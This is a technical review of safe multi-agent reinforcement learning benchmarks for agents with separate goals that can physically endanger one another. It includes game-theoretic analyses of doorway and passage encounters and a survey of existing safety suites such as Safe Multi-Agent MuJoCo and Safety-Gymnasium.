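# Benchmarks for multi-agent reinforcement learning in which agents have different goals and can physically endanger one another

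## What is being tested: separate goals, physical coupling and safety constraints

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn a high score. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents learn in the same environment at the same time. The problem is harder when each agent has its own goal and the agents move through a shared physical space, usually a simulated one, where they can damage one another, as when cars from different manufacturers meet at a junction. A benchmark for this setting fixes a set of tasks and a way of scoring them, so that researchers can compare methods on how well each agent does and how often agents collide. No widely adopted benchmark seems to exist for exactly this combination, and many environments that look suitable lack one of these features.

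Two delivery robots, A and B, are on opposite sides of a doorway that fits only one robot at a time. Each has a target in the room the other is leaving. The environment's *state* at each time step consists of the robots' positions and speeds. Each robot chooses an *action*, such as a motor command, using a rule called its *policy*. The environment then moves to a new state, and each robot receives a number called the *reward*, which might be ten points for arriving minus a little for each second on the way. An *episode* is one run, from the starting positions until both robots have arrived or time is up. Learning means changing the policy over many episodes to increase the total reward.

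*Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025) groups this doorway with other tight encounters, such as hallways, crossings and blind corners. A social mini-game occurs when, for some pair of robots, every preferred path of one conflicts with every preferred path of the other for longer than some minimum time. Preferred paths are those a robot would choose if nothing were in its way. If B has an equally good route through a second door, there is no game, and a test built on that floor plan would measure very little. *Deadlock-free, Safe, and Decentralized Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (2023) reports physical trials in a doorway, a corridor intersection and a hallway, using small race cars, a wheeled Jackal and a four-legged Spot.

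### Three separate questions

A "yes" to any one of these questions about a benchmark does not answer the other two: whether the robots share a reward, whether they can physically affect each other, and whether there is a separate signal for safety.

If one company owns both robots, it can give each of them the same reward, such as the sum of both robots' points. This *shared reward* makes the robots a team: when A waits, B's points make up for the ones A loses. If two companies own them, each robot learns from its own points and the goals are *non-shared*. Non-shared goals needn't be opposed. Here both robots can arrive, and they conflict only over who goes first. Game theorists call the broad class *general-sum*, and the case where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss *zero-sum*. *Coopetition-Gym v1* (2026) describes a continuum between team and zero-sum play, with an adjustable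 parameter that sets the relative weight of cooperation and competition.

Agents that share a reward can still endanger one another. *Co2PO* (2026), a paper on constrained learning for teams, attributes many safety failures to breakdowns in timing, intent or mutual awareness rather than to conflicting incentives. For example, two robots with the same reward can collide in a doorway because each one's policy works only if the other robot stops. A collision count alone therefore can't show that differing goals caused the collisions. The natural control is to rerun the same scene with every agent receiving the sum of all the rewards and count the collisions that remain.

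*Physical coupling* means that one agent's action changes another agent's physical state, or changes which actions are safe for it. Agents can have opposed goals and a joint safety limit without being physically coupled. In Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), *Provably Efficient Generalized Lagrangian Policy Optimization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, two players compete over one reward, but each moves through its own state space, which the other cannot affect, so they cannot collide. Besides the reward, they share only a limit on the sum of two running totals, one per player. If one player uses up more of the limit, less remains for the other.

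A designer can put safety inside the reward, for example by deducting five points for a collision. Alternatively, the environment can report a separate *cost*, a number that is positive when something unsafe happens, and the designer can set a *budget*, the largest expected total cost allowed. In *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026) object to the deduction because someone has to tune its size and no size guarantees that the learned policy respects the limit. The deduction also makes benchmark scores harder to interpret, because a reader who sees a score of 7 can't tell whether the run was slow and collision-free or fast with a crash.

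### How tightly the bodies are coupled

The weakest form of physical coupling is collision in shared space. Chandra and colleagues define a collision between robots $i$ and $j$ as $\mathcal{C}^i \cap \mathcal{C}^j \neq \emptyset$, where $\mathcal{C}^i$ is the region that robot $i$ occupies (in practice they enlarge the regions by a safety margin). The robots exert no force on each other until they touch, but each robot's position limits the other's safe actions well before that.

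In pushing contact, the bodies keep touching. If A leans on B in the door frame, B's next position depends on both agents' motors. Because contact may be part of the task, the designer has to specify what counts as harm, such as a force above some limit or a fall.

Agents that carry a load together exert force on one another through it for most of the episode. In *Decentralized Aerial Manipulation of a Cable-Suspended Load using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zeng, Matoses Gimenez and colleagues (2025) flew three small drones with a load hanging from their cables. Each drone observed only its own state and the load's pose, so the drones coordinated through the load. *Decentralized Navigation of a Cable-Towed Load using Quadrupedal Robot Team via MARL* (2025) addresses walking robots whose cables are sometimes taut and sometimes slack, which switches the physical coupling on and off.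 According to that paper, much of the learning research on robot teams neglects physical interaction, and the research that includes it typically assumes rigid connections.

Safety under this kind of coupling can be very hard to achieve even when agents share a goal. In the transport task of *SafeDiSTL* (2026), agents move a package to a goal, and a run counts as a safe success only if the package arrives without touching an obstacle. The paper's own method did best of those compared, with safe success in 35.6% of runs with one obstacle, 16.2% with two and 3.5% with three. Because the safety condition applies to the package, it isn't obvious which agent should be penalized when the package touches an obstacle.

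Agents that control parts of the same body are at the far end of the range of physical coupling. In *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), a suite of simulated safety tasks, different agents control different body segments of a single robot, so a torque at one joint disturbs all the others almost at once. However, all the agents receive one common reward.

The drones also shared a reward. In these examples, agents that are more tightly coupled have more similar goals, probably because people rarely build machines to carry a load together with a rival. The closest to an exception is a trial in which Zeng and colleagues replaced the learned policy of one of the three drones with a conventional controller and commanded it to move first 0.7 metres outwards and then 0.3 metres inwards. The other two compensated for the pull on the load. But the third drone was following fixed commands,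 with no reward of its own and no learning, so the trial shows robustness to a disturbance more than it shows safety among agents with different goals.

### The constrained Markov game

The standard model that holds all of this is the *constrained Markov game*. There are $n$ agents. In state $s_t$ agent $i$ draws an action from its policy $\pi_i$, and the actions together form the joint action $a_t = (a_t^1, \dots, a_t^n)$. The next state follows the probabilities $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. Agent $i$ receives the reward $r_i(s_t, a_t)$ and incurs the cost $c_i(s_t, a_t)$. A discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count for less. Write $\pi = (\pi_1, \dots, \pi_n)$ for the joint policy and $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except $i$. Then

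$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_i(s_t, a_t)\Big], \qquad C_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_i(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

and agent $i$ faces the problem

$$\max_{\pi_i} J_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C_i(\pi_i, \pi_{-i}) \le d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is its budget. Kushwaha and colleagues allow several costs per agent, each with its own limit, which changes nothing essential.

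In these formulas, physical coupling appears in $P$ and $c_i$, because both depend on what every agent does. The constraint is the separate safety signal, and the subscript $i$ on $r_i$ allows agents to have different goals. If all agents share a reward, so that $r_i = r$ for every agent, all the $J_i$ become one function $J$, and the $n$ problems reduce to finding the joint policy with the highest $J(\pi)$ that keeps every $C_i(\pi)$ within its budget. Ji and colleagues use this version and call it fully cooperative. They also let agent $i$'s cost depend only on the state and on $i$'s own action, so another agent can raise it only by changing the state. *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, He and colleagues, 2023) makes cost depend on the joint action instead, because whether a car entering an intersection causes a crash depends on what the other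 cars do.

The constraint limits an average. If a collision has a cost of 1 and ends the episode, a budget of 0.1 permits a collision in one in ten episodes, ignoring the discount.

A safety constraint can be folded into the reward by choosing a weight $\lambda$ and training each agent on $r_i - \lambda c_i$. For a single agent, theory supports a version of this in which the learner adjusts the weight during training. With several agents it can fail, as a small example from Alatur and colleagues shows. Two agents each choose between two actions. Both get a reward of 3 if they both pick the first action, 4 if they both pick the second and 2 if they differ. Both picking the second also incurs a cost of 1, and the expected cost must not exceed a budget of 1/2. If the agents choose independently, the best they can safely do is to each pick the second action with probability of about 0.71, which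 uses the whole budget and gives an expected reward of about 3.09. No fixed weight makes this the best policy. When $\lambda$ is below 1, the agents score highest by both picking the second action, which always exceeds the budget. When it is above 1, they score highest by both picking the first, for a reward of 3. At exactly 1, where the adjusted weight ends up, these two outcomes tie, and a learner may return either. A central controller could toss one coin to choose the same action for both agents and get an expected reward of 3.5 within the budget, but agents that choose separately have no common coin. The agents in this example share a reward, so the failure comes from choosing independently and doesn't require conflicting goals.

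### Constrained Nash equilibrium

When $n$ agents have separate rewards, each has its own maximisation problem, and the solution to each problem depends on the solutions to the others. The usual solution concept is the *constrained Nash equilibrium*, a set of policies in which no agent can raise its own reward by changing only its own policy while still meeting its constraints. Ding and colleagues trace the idea to work by Altman and Shwartz in 2000.

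The doorway makes this concrete. Suppose each robot either goes or waits, with these invented rewards (A's first):

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | 10, 10, and a collision that costs each robot 1 | 10, 8 |
| **A waits** | 8, 10 | 0, 0 |

When both budgets are zero, B has to wait if A goes and does best to go if A waits. There are exactly two equilibria, "A first" and "B first". A scores more in one and B in the other, so no single joint policy is best for both. Alatur and colleagues point out more generally that one joint policy may be unable to maximise every agent's reward at once, and *Rate optimal learning of equilibria from data* (2025) notes that in general-sum games even the value of an equilibrium need not be unique.

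Suppose B's delivery is urgent and arriving second is worth only 4 points to it. A team maximising the sum of the rewards would send B first, for 18 points instead of 14. With separate rewards, "A first" is still an equilibrium because neither robot gains by changing its action alone. If A waited, both robots would stand still and A would drop from 10 points to 0. If B went, the robots would crash. A team benchmark can score a method by how far its total is from 18, but a benchmark with separate goals has no such target unless the designer first decides how to weigh A's points against B's.

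Having two equilibria is itself a hazard. If robot A comes from a training run that settled on "A first" and robot B from a run that settled on "B first", both will go when they are put together, even though neither run had any collisions at the end of training.

Agents can still collide in equilibrium. Raising both budgets to 0.1 makes "A always goes, B goes one time in ten" an equilibrium, since B gets more reward by going and uses all the risk it is allowed. If the designer counts collisions only against B's budget, A's constraint never binds, "B first" stops being an equilibrium, and A always goes through the door. An agent may also have no safe policy at all. Kushwaha and colleagues observe that when others act recklessly, an agent may be unable to guarantee its own safety without giving up a great deal of reward.

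Some papers also use the term *generalized Nash equilibrium*, the older name for the same idea in games without changing states, but the term doesn't reliably indicate that agents have separate goals. *Safe distributed generalized Nash equilibrium seeking via control barrier functions* (Meng, Li and Pavel, 2026) uses it for non-cooperative games with safety written into a joint constraint, whereas *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* (2024) uses it for cooperative games.

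### Where the existing work lies

Kushwaha and colleagues divide safe multi-agent learning the same way. In the cooperative case, agents share a reward, or have closely aligned ones, and typically share safety constraints, such as avoiding collisions within the team. In the competitive or general-sum case, each agent has its own reward, and the constraints may be private or may apply to everyone, as traffic rules do. They report that most existing work treats the cooperative case, which they attribute to multi-agent learning being easiest when agents are either one team or two exact opponents. They list safe learning among agents with competing objectives, such as cars from different manufacturers, as an open problem, and say that algorithms for computing constrained Nash equilibria are not well developed.

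This is the judgement of people who have read the field, and although they give no count of papers, it fits what others report. *Coopetition-Gym v1* makes a similar complaint about multi-agent benchmarks in general, whether or not they address safety, but its examples of mixed motives are supply chains and joint ventures, where the harm isn't physical. The work that handles separate rewards under constraints is largely mathematical. Jordan, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Learning in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, prove that agents can approach a constrained Nash equilibrium while each observes only its own actions and rewards and a common state. Their proof covers games in which a single function tracks what any agent gains by changing its policy alone. Alatur and colleagues prove convergence for the same class, but only with finitely many states and actions, so their proof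 doesn't cover two real robots at a door, whose positions and speeds are continuous.

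## How different goals lead to safety violations

Two robots at a doorway can each take the best action for their own reward and still collide. When agents have different goals, safety violations can arise in at least five ways. Two agents may compete for the same space. One may rely on the other to get out of the way. An agent may gain from a move that harms another, or may move so that another has no safe action left. Because all the agents are learning at once, a response that was safe earlier in training may become unsafe. Most of these problems can also occur in a team with a shared reward.

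### Contesting the same space

Robots A and B are at opposite ends of a passage wide enough for only one. Each either goes or yields. If one goes and the other yields, the one that goes gets 10 and the other gets 4. If both yield, they waste time and get 2 each. If both go, they collide and each loses $C$. The collision penalty is part of the reward, and no budget limits collisions in this example.

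| | B goes | B yields |
|---|---|---|
| **A goes** | −C, −C | 10, 4 |
| **A yields** | 4, 10 | 2, 2 |

The game closely resembles Chicken, which *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (2026) describes as two cars approaching an intersection from different roads, where going is the best outcome for a car, but only if the other stops. A player that yields in Chicken does better if the other yields too, whereas a robot that yields in this game does worse, because both robots are then still waiting. But in both games each player does best by doing the opposite of the other, so they have the same kinds of equilibria.

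As at the doorway, there are two equilibria without collisions, "A goes, B yields" and "B goes, A yields". In each, one robot gets 10 and the other gets less, but the game doesn't determine which robot gets more. If the robots are identical and choose independently, they have the same policy, and the only equilibrium where that is true is a *mixed* one, in which each robot goes with some probability $q$.

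To find $q$, take A's side. A is willing to randomise only if going and yielding earn it the same on average:

$$10(1-q) - Cq = 2(1-q) + 4q.$$

The left side is what A gets by going, when B yields with probability $1-q$ and goes with probability $q$. The right side is what A gets by yielding. Collecting terms gives $8 = (12+C)q$, so

$$q = \frac{8}{12+C}, \qquad \text{collision rate} = q^2 = \frac{64}{(12+C)^2}.$$

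| Penalty $C$ | Each robot goes | Both go (collision) | Both yield | One passes | Average reward per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25% | 6.25% | 56.25% | 37.5% | 2.50 |
| 68 | 10% | 1% | 81% | 18% | 2.20 |
| 788 | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 1.98% | 2.02 |

A larger collision penalty lowers the collision rate, but no finite penalty brings it to zero. If neither robot ever entered the passage, robot A could enter without risk and get 10 instead of 2, so this can't be an equilibrium. In equilibrium, the risk of collision must be high enough to offset the gain from entering.

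The penalty also reduces collisions only by making the robots stand still more often, and cutting the collision rate by a factor of 100 requires multiplying $12+C$ by ten. At $C=68$, both robots yield in 81% of meetings. Judged only by collisions, they look much safer than the robots at $C=20$, but they get through the passage half as often. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) warns of a similar problem in a driving simulator, where a collision penalty can lead agents to freeze on the road and never head for their goals. The paper suggests giving agents enough positive reward early in training, so the cause there may be simpler.

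Learning methods that tune the penalty automatically have the same problem. In the standard update that Kushwaha and colleagues describe, the weight on the cost rises while the average cost is above the budget and falls while it is below. If the robots stay in the mixed equilibrium, the weight settles at 68 when the budget is one collision per hundred meetings, but when the budget is zero, the weight rises forever and the average reward falls towards 2.

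A team that receives the sum of both rewards gets 14 when one robot passes, 4 when both yield and $-2C$ when they collide. It does best by assigning one robot to go, which avoids collisions. Robots with separate rewards behave the same way in either of their unequal equilibria, so different goals don't make collisions unavoidable here. Whether the robots collide depends on which equilibrium they reach, and separate rewards make that harder to settle because each robot does better in a different unequal equilibrium, while the team's total is the same in both.

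Suppose a traffic light picks one robot at random to show green and shows the other red. The robot with green gets 10 by going and 2 by yielding, and the robot with red gets 4 by yielding and loses $C$ by going, so both do best to obey. They average 7 each and never collide. This is a *correlated equilibrium*, in which the agents condition their actions on a common signal. As *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* notes, a Nash equilibrium is the special case where the agents' choices are statistically independent. A benchmark designer can therefore remove the collisions by accident, without changing the agents' goals, by letting the agents observe something that tells them apart, such as who arrived first.

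One way to predict which equilibrium learning agents will reach is evolutionary stability, a common criterion for choosing between equilibria. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) points out that this criterion selects the mixed equilibrium in Chicken, and it does the same in the passage. That result applies to a single population whose members can't tell which role they have. Training one network to control every robot creates nearly the same situation if the network's input doesn't distinguish one end of the passage from the other.

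Separately trained agents can settle into unequal roles. *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves* (Reddi and Vinnicombe, 2025) describes two agents trained to cross a 64-by-64 grid on conflicting paths. Each agent received a reward for reaching the far edge, a large penalty for colliding and a small penalty for every frame it took. Although the starting positions were symmetric, one agent learned to drive straight to its target and the other learned to step aside or wait. Whichever agent found its reward first became the aggressive one. This is the unequal, collision-free equilibrium, though the paper gives no collision counts and a grid with two agents is much simpler than traffic.

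In denser scenes, agents compete for space in a much less orderly way. In *Learning to Simulate Self-Driven Particles System with Coordinated Policy Optimization*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2021) put about 30 cars at a simulated intersection without traffic lights. When they trained each car on its own reward, about 60% of the cars reached their destinations. The cars tended to rush into the middle, where they crashed or blocked one another. The paper's method, which gives some weight to the rewards of nearby cars, raised the figure to 79%.

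Real robots also have more than one chance to yield. *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, 2026) uses a version of Chicken with many turns. A pedestrian and a vehicle approach a crossing point, and each chooses to move fast or slow at every step. In equilibrium, each becomes more likely to yield on a given turn as they get closer, but the chance that someone has yielded by the end never quite reaches 1, so some collisions remain even though both can reconsider at every step.

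### Relying on the other agent to get out of the way

In the equilibrium "A goes, B yields", A is safe only because B stops. Suppose B's sensors fail in a share $\varepsilon$ of meetings, and B then drives into the passage without noticing A. By the same calculation as before, going still earns A more than yielding as long as $\varepsilon$ is below $8/(12+C)$, which is 25% at $C=20$. If B fails in one meeting out of five, A still does best by going, and the robots collide that often, over three times the collision rate of the mixed equilibrium.

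A team maximizing the summed reward would also rely on B, but less, because A ignores the crash's effect on B when it maximizes only its own reward. For the team, sending A through stops being worthwhile once $\varepsilon$ exceeds $5/(12+C)$, or about 16% at $C=20$.

Soni and Fox explain that if an autonomous vehicle stops for every obstacle, pedestrians learn that they can push in front of it, and the vehicle may make no progress at all. They propose programming the vehicle with a small chance of not yielding, as a credible threat. They tested this with 27 people, who each made 20 crossings in front of a small vehicle limited to 0.2 metres per second. Because the vehicle's usual obstacle avoidance was off, a safety operator rode in it and could cut the power to the motors by releasing a handle.

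The vehicle hit nobody, but the operator had to make three emergency stops. The subjects involved all said afterwards that they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without that protection. Three stops in 540 crossings is not much evidence, but the rest of the data supports the same conclusion. Under the best-fitting model, subjects valued avoiding a collision at only 3 seconds of their time, whereas the vehicle's controller was set to 100. Soni and Fox suggest that confidence in the operator may partly explain the low value. They also mention the low speeds and that their model counts a near miss as a crash.

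An emergency brake in a benchmark can change how the other agents behave. If every rival in a simulator stops automatically, driving straight at them is a good policy, and a learning agent is likely to find it. The agent will have very few collisions with these rivals, but it will collide with agents that don't have the brake.

### Harm that falls on a different agent

A car cuts into a gap and saves a second. The car behind it brakes hard, and a third car runs into the braking car. The first car drives on undamaged.

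*Towards Learning Multi-agent Negotiations via Self-Play* (2020) trains simulated cars to merge. The remaining collisions happened most often because the vehicle ahead of the trained car stopped suddenly. In one case the trained car stopped in time, but the vehicle behind it could not.

In the constrained Markov game, each agent has to limit only its own cost, so the constraint doesn't discourage a car from cutting in if doing so raises only the costs of the two cars behind. In the narrow passage, by contrast, a higher penalty at least made both robots more careful. Suppose cutting in is worth 1 point, and in 2% of cases it leads to a crash in which each of the two cars behind loses 68 points. The expected harm is 2.72 points, yet the first car gains from cutting in however large the penalty is, unless a rule for assigning fault charges it for the crash. Raising the penalty may even increase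 the danger, since the other cars will learn to leave longer gaps, which are easier to cut into.

Of the five mechanisms, this one depends most directly on separate goals. Agents rewarded for their team's total score have a clear reason not to cut in, but partial concern for others may not be enough to prevent it. Peng and colleagues found that cars trained with their method learned to yield and queue, but also to cut in and rush.

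### A move that leaves another agent with no safe action

Two drones fly towards each other along a straight hallway, each at 1 metre per second. They can change speed by at most 0.5 metres per second every second, and they must stay half a metre apart. If both brake, each needs 1 metre to stop, so a gap of 2.5 metres is enough. If the second drone doesn't slow down, the first has to brake and then back away until it is retreating at the same speed. This takes 4 seconds, during which the gap shrinks by 4 metres, so the initial gap must be at least 4.5 metres. If they start 3 metres apart, the first drone can stay safe only if the second slows down too.

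*Resolving Conflicting Constraints in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Layered Safety* (Choi, Aloor and colleagues, 2025) is the source of these speed and distance limits and defines both kinds of safe state. One set contains the states from which a pair of agents can stay apart forever if both try. A smaller set contains the states from which an agent can stay safe whatever the other does. The paper's safety filter replaces dangerous actions before the agent carries them out, and it normally uses the larger set. Agents can propose selfish actions, but the method relies on all of them applying the filter, which is a strong assumption when they belong to different owners.

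A third agent can remove the last safe action even when all the agents cooperate. If another drone is close behind the first one in the hallway, the first drone can back away to avoid the drone in front or hold position to avoid the one behind, but no action avoids both. *Collaborative Safety-Critical Formation Control with Obstacle Avoidance* (2024) illustrates the same conflict with an agent whose two neighbours each need it to move in a certain way, where it can satisfy either neighbour but not both.

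Choi and colleagues show this with air taxis, which are harder to keep apart because they can't stop in mid-air and turn only slowly. The filter keeps two aircraft apart when one is flying at 110 knots and the other is ahead of it on a conflicting course. The researchers then add a third aircraft, placed so that each of the three pairs is still inside its own safe set. All three aircraft try to avoid a collision but still come too close. The set of states that are safe for all three is smaller than the overlap of the three pairwise safe sets, and researchers call the difference the "leaky corner". An agent that enters it must violate at least one constraint.

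Choi and colleagues describe finding the leaky corners without redoing the whole analysis for all the agents together as an open problem, and that joint analysis quickly becomes too large to compute. So researchers still use the overlap of the safe sets. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026), which covers uncrewed boats, builds its combined safe set this way because finding one function for all the vehicles is "not trivial".

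When all agents use such filters, conflicting constraints may be the main thing to look for. *Ontology-Compiled Control Barrier Functions for Heterogeneous Robot Teams* (2026) proves that, in its model, safety is lost only after some agent has faced mutually exclusive constraints. A benchmark could therefore log every moment at which an agent's filter has no solution, even if no collision follows.

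Choi and colleagues compared three methods on simulated drones. With four drones, near-collisions occurred in at most 0.04% of the recorded time steps under any method. With eight drones in two facing lines, they occurred in 9.1% of time steps with a learned safety function, 8.8% with one derived by hand, and none with the paper's own method, which trains agents to avoid crowded encounters. Conflicting constraints may not explain the whole increase, because the starting layout also changed and the learned function may have performed poorly with more drones than were used in its training.

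Teams can also reach states that are safe at the moment but that no joint policy can keep safe. Two cars that are still apart but moving too fast to stop in time are in such a state. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* starts from this problem, though it covers only agents with a shared reward. Separate goals add a motive for causing these states. A racing driver who squeezes a rival against a wall gains a place and leaves the rival no way out.

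Agents can avoid collisions by agreeing in advance who may use which space. In *Decentralized Contingency MPC based on Safe Sets for Nonlinear Multi-agent Collision Avoidance* (2026), every agent keeps a fallback plan that stays inside its own region, and no two regions overlap. The paper proves that if every agent has such a plan at the start, every agent will have one at each later step. The proof depends on every agent following the scheme, but a rival that has learned only to maximise its own reward has no reason to stay in its region.

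### Policies that change during training

Suppose that A and B meet repeatedly at the narrow passage and update their policies at the same time, each switching to the best response to what the other did last. At first both yield. Each would have received 10 instead of 2 by going, so next time both go and collide. Now each would have done better by yielding, so both yield again. They collide in every second meeting for as long as they keep learning, because each responds to a policy that the other has just changed.

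Learning algorithms take smaller steps than this, which weakens the cycle, and chance differences between the agents can break it, as seems to have happened in Reddi and Vinnicombe's grid. But separate goals do not cause the cycle. With the summed reward, one robot going alone would raise the total from 4 to 14, so both switch to going and still collide. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Convergence to Generalized Nash Equilibrium* identifies the general difficulty for teams: under a shared constraint, every agent's update changes which actions are feasible for the others. The paper's solution is to update one agent at a time, which works immediately in the passage. If only A updates, it switches to going, and B's best response is then to keep yielding.

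Freezing the policies at the end of training stops the cycle, but a frozen policy may still work well only with the agents it trained with. Peng and colleagues tested their cars with different amounts of traffic. At the roundabout and the intersection, the cars trained on their own rewards did worse in light traffic than in the heavy traffic they had trained in, although light traffic should be easier. Pairing agents from different training runs is a harder test of the same weakness.

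### Using a shared reward as a control

The control run mentioned earlier, in which every agent learns from the sum of all the rewards, can help tell these mechanisms apart. The agents must also share penalties and costs. Otherwise, the car that cuts in still receives no penalty when the cars behind it crash.

The control should get rid of most harm to bystanders. It will leave collisions caused by conflicting constraints and by policies that shift during training, except where selfish moves brought them about. For contested space the answer depends on a detail that is easy to overlook, namely whether the agents share a network. Two robots that can take different roles will have no collisions as a team. If they must both go with the same probability $q$, then the expected total reward is

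$$28q(1-q) + 4(1-q)^2 - 2Cq^2,$$

which is highest at $q = 5/(12+C)$. At $C=20$ this team collides in 2.4% of meetings, compared with 6.25% for the robots with separate rewards. So even a perfectly trained team can have collisions, and the designer should keep the network arrangement the same in both runs. If one run uses a single network and the other uses separate ones, the comparison will mix up the effect of goals with the effect of being able to take turns.

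A control run in which the agents share a goal may not train at all. The closest thing to one is an experiment by Peng and colleagues, who retrained their cars on the average reward of everyone on the road. No car reached its destination in any of their five traffic scenes. They attribute this to the difficulty of connecting one car's behaviour with the average reward of dozens. *Learning Cooperative Multi-Agent Policies with Partial Reward Decoupling* (2021) also trains agents on both individual and summed rewards, and names the noisier learning signal as the main drawback of the sum. If the cars never arrive, their collision count can't show the effect of goals, because they may be crashing from incompetence or hardly moving. Comparing the two runs makes sense only when their success rates are similar, which is probably easiest to achieve with two to four agents.

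With more agents, it seems more promising to vary gradually how much each agent's reward depends on the rewards of others. Peng and colleagues also trained cars on the average reward of the cars near them, and these cars did learn in most scenes. At the intersection, 67% arrived, compared with 60% when cars were trained on individual rewards, but in a parking lot only 6% arrived, compared with 61%. Their main method blends a car's own reward with this neighbourhood average, so a designer could vary the blend in steps and plot the collision rate at each one.

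In the narrow passage, if each robot receives its own reward plus $w$ times the other's, the mixed equilibrium becomes

$$q = \frac{8+2w}{(1+w)(12+C)}.$$

At $C=20$, the collision rate falls from 6.25% at $w=0$ to 3.5% at $w=0.5$ and 2.4% at $w=1$. A similar curve from a real benchmark, with a steady success rate, would be fairly good evidence that separate goals were causing collisions. A flat curve would suggest poor coordination or conflicting constraints.

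Replays can help explain the collisions that remain at $w=1$. The designer freezes the policies, rewinds each collision by a few seconds and lets a planner control all the agents at once. If the planner finds a way to avoid the collision, the agents failed to coordinate. If it doesn't, the collision was probably already unavoidable, and the designer can rewind further until the planner finds a way out, then check which agent's move eliminated that option.

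## Why the standard safe multi-agent suites do not test different goals

Most papers on safe multi-agent learning use Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym or the velocity tasks of Safety-Gymnasium. In these suites, all the agents receive one shared reward, so they provide only the control run for a test of different goals. The agents are mostly parts of a single robot, so their physical coupling is about as strong as it can be.

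### One robot, several agents

The design comes from Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which *FACMAC* (2020) introduced as a benchmark for cooperative control. MuJoCo is a physics simulator with a popular set of walking robots, and a single agent normally controls each robot. *FACMAC* treats the robot as a graph of joints linked by body segments, cuts the graph into pieces and gives each piece to a different agent. The paper uses several agents in one robot because delays, limited bandwidth and noisy sensors can keep information about one part of the body from reaching the others.

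The Ant is a four-legged robot with two motorized joints in each leg. A label such as "2x4 Ant" means that two agents control four joints each, so one agent might control the front legs and the other the back legs. In the 4x2 version, each agent controls one leg.

Agents that each control part of one robot's body still share one task. *Multiagent Model-based Credit Assignment for Continuous Control* (2021) splits a simulated cheetah this way and gives every agent the same reward, based on measures of the whole robot's performance such as distance travelled, energy used and stability.

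In *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation* (2021), Gu, Kuba and colleagues kept the robots, physics and rewards but added walls and moving "bombs" that produce a safety cost when the robot gets too close. They also added costs to Robosuite, a set of tasks for robot arms. Their project page, *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Robot Control*, presents a third suite, built on the simulator Isaac Gym. Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks also use split MuJoCo robots, with a speed limit instead of obstacles.

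| Task | What each agent controls | What the shared reward is for | What produces a cost of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe MuJoCo: Ant, ManyAgent Ant | Some of the leg joints | Moving forward | Torso less than 1.8 m from a wall, or robot topples |
| Safe MuJoCo: HalfCheetah | Some of the leg joints | Moving forward | Torso less than 9 m from a moving bomb |
| Safe Robosuite: Lift, Stack | One to four joints of an arm | Lifting or stacking an object | Gripper within 0.02 m of the table |
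| Safe Robosuite: TwoArmPegInHole | One whole arm, or one joint | Inserting a peg into a hole | Peg in or too near a marked area |
| Safe Isaac Gym: ShadowHandOver | Parts of two robot hands | Passing an object between the hands | A finger of the first hand leaves its allowed range |
| Safety-Gymnasium: velocity tasks | Some of one robot's joints | Moving fast | Robot exceeds a speed limit |

Gu and colleagues call the first two suites "fully cooperative", and the project page describes the tasks of all three as cooperative.

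The names of these suites can be misleading. Most of the tasks in the first three have only one robot, although Kushwaha and colleagues list them as multi-robot tasks. The coupling can be looser in the peg task, which has two arms, and the hand-over task, which has two hands. In Safety-Gymnasium's version of the hand-over task, the first hand can't reach the second and has to throw the object, so the hands affect each other only through the object.

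Gu and colleagues illustrate the need for safe multi-agent learning with two cars that enter a junction unaware of each other. None of their environments contains anything like this. For the split robots, they give the application of modular robots, which people can quickly assemble from parts for different tasks.

### The costs hardly differ either

A constrained Markov game allows each agent to have its own cost, but most of these tasks make no use of that. In the Ant tasks, the cost depends on the height of the torso and its distance from the wall. In the velocity tasks it is

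$$c_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sqrt{v_x^2 + v_y^2} > v_{\text{limit}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $v_x$ and $v_y$ are the components of the robot's velocity (robots that move along a line need only $|v_x|$). Both formulas describe the whole body. If the back legs push the Ant towards a wall, the front legs incur exactly the same cost, so no agent can gain by moving danger onto another. The agents also have no reason to compete for space, because the torso can be in only one place and they all get the same reward for it. The violations that remain come from poor coordination, from policies that change during training, or from a learner that trades too much safety for reward.

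The hand tasks are a partial exception, since the limit applies to a finger on only one of the hands. In one of Safety-Gymnasium's versions, a forefinger joint that can move 20 degrees to either side produces a cost when it moves beyond 10 degrees. But both hands still get the same reward, which grows as the object approaches its target position and orientation.

It is also unclear what danger the speed limit represents. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Safe Multi-Agent* documentation page, users can divide a robot among agents in many ways, but the developers set limits by experiment for only eight typical combinations. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) lists a limit of 2.522 for the Ant with two agents and 2.418 with four. The speed at which a robot becomes dangerous shouldn't depend on how many programs control its legs, so the limits look more like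 a way of setting the difficulty.

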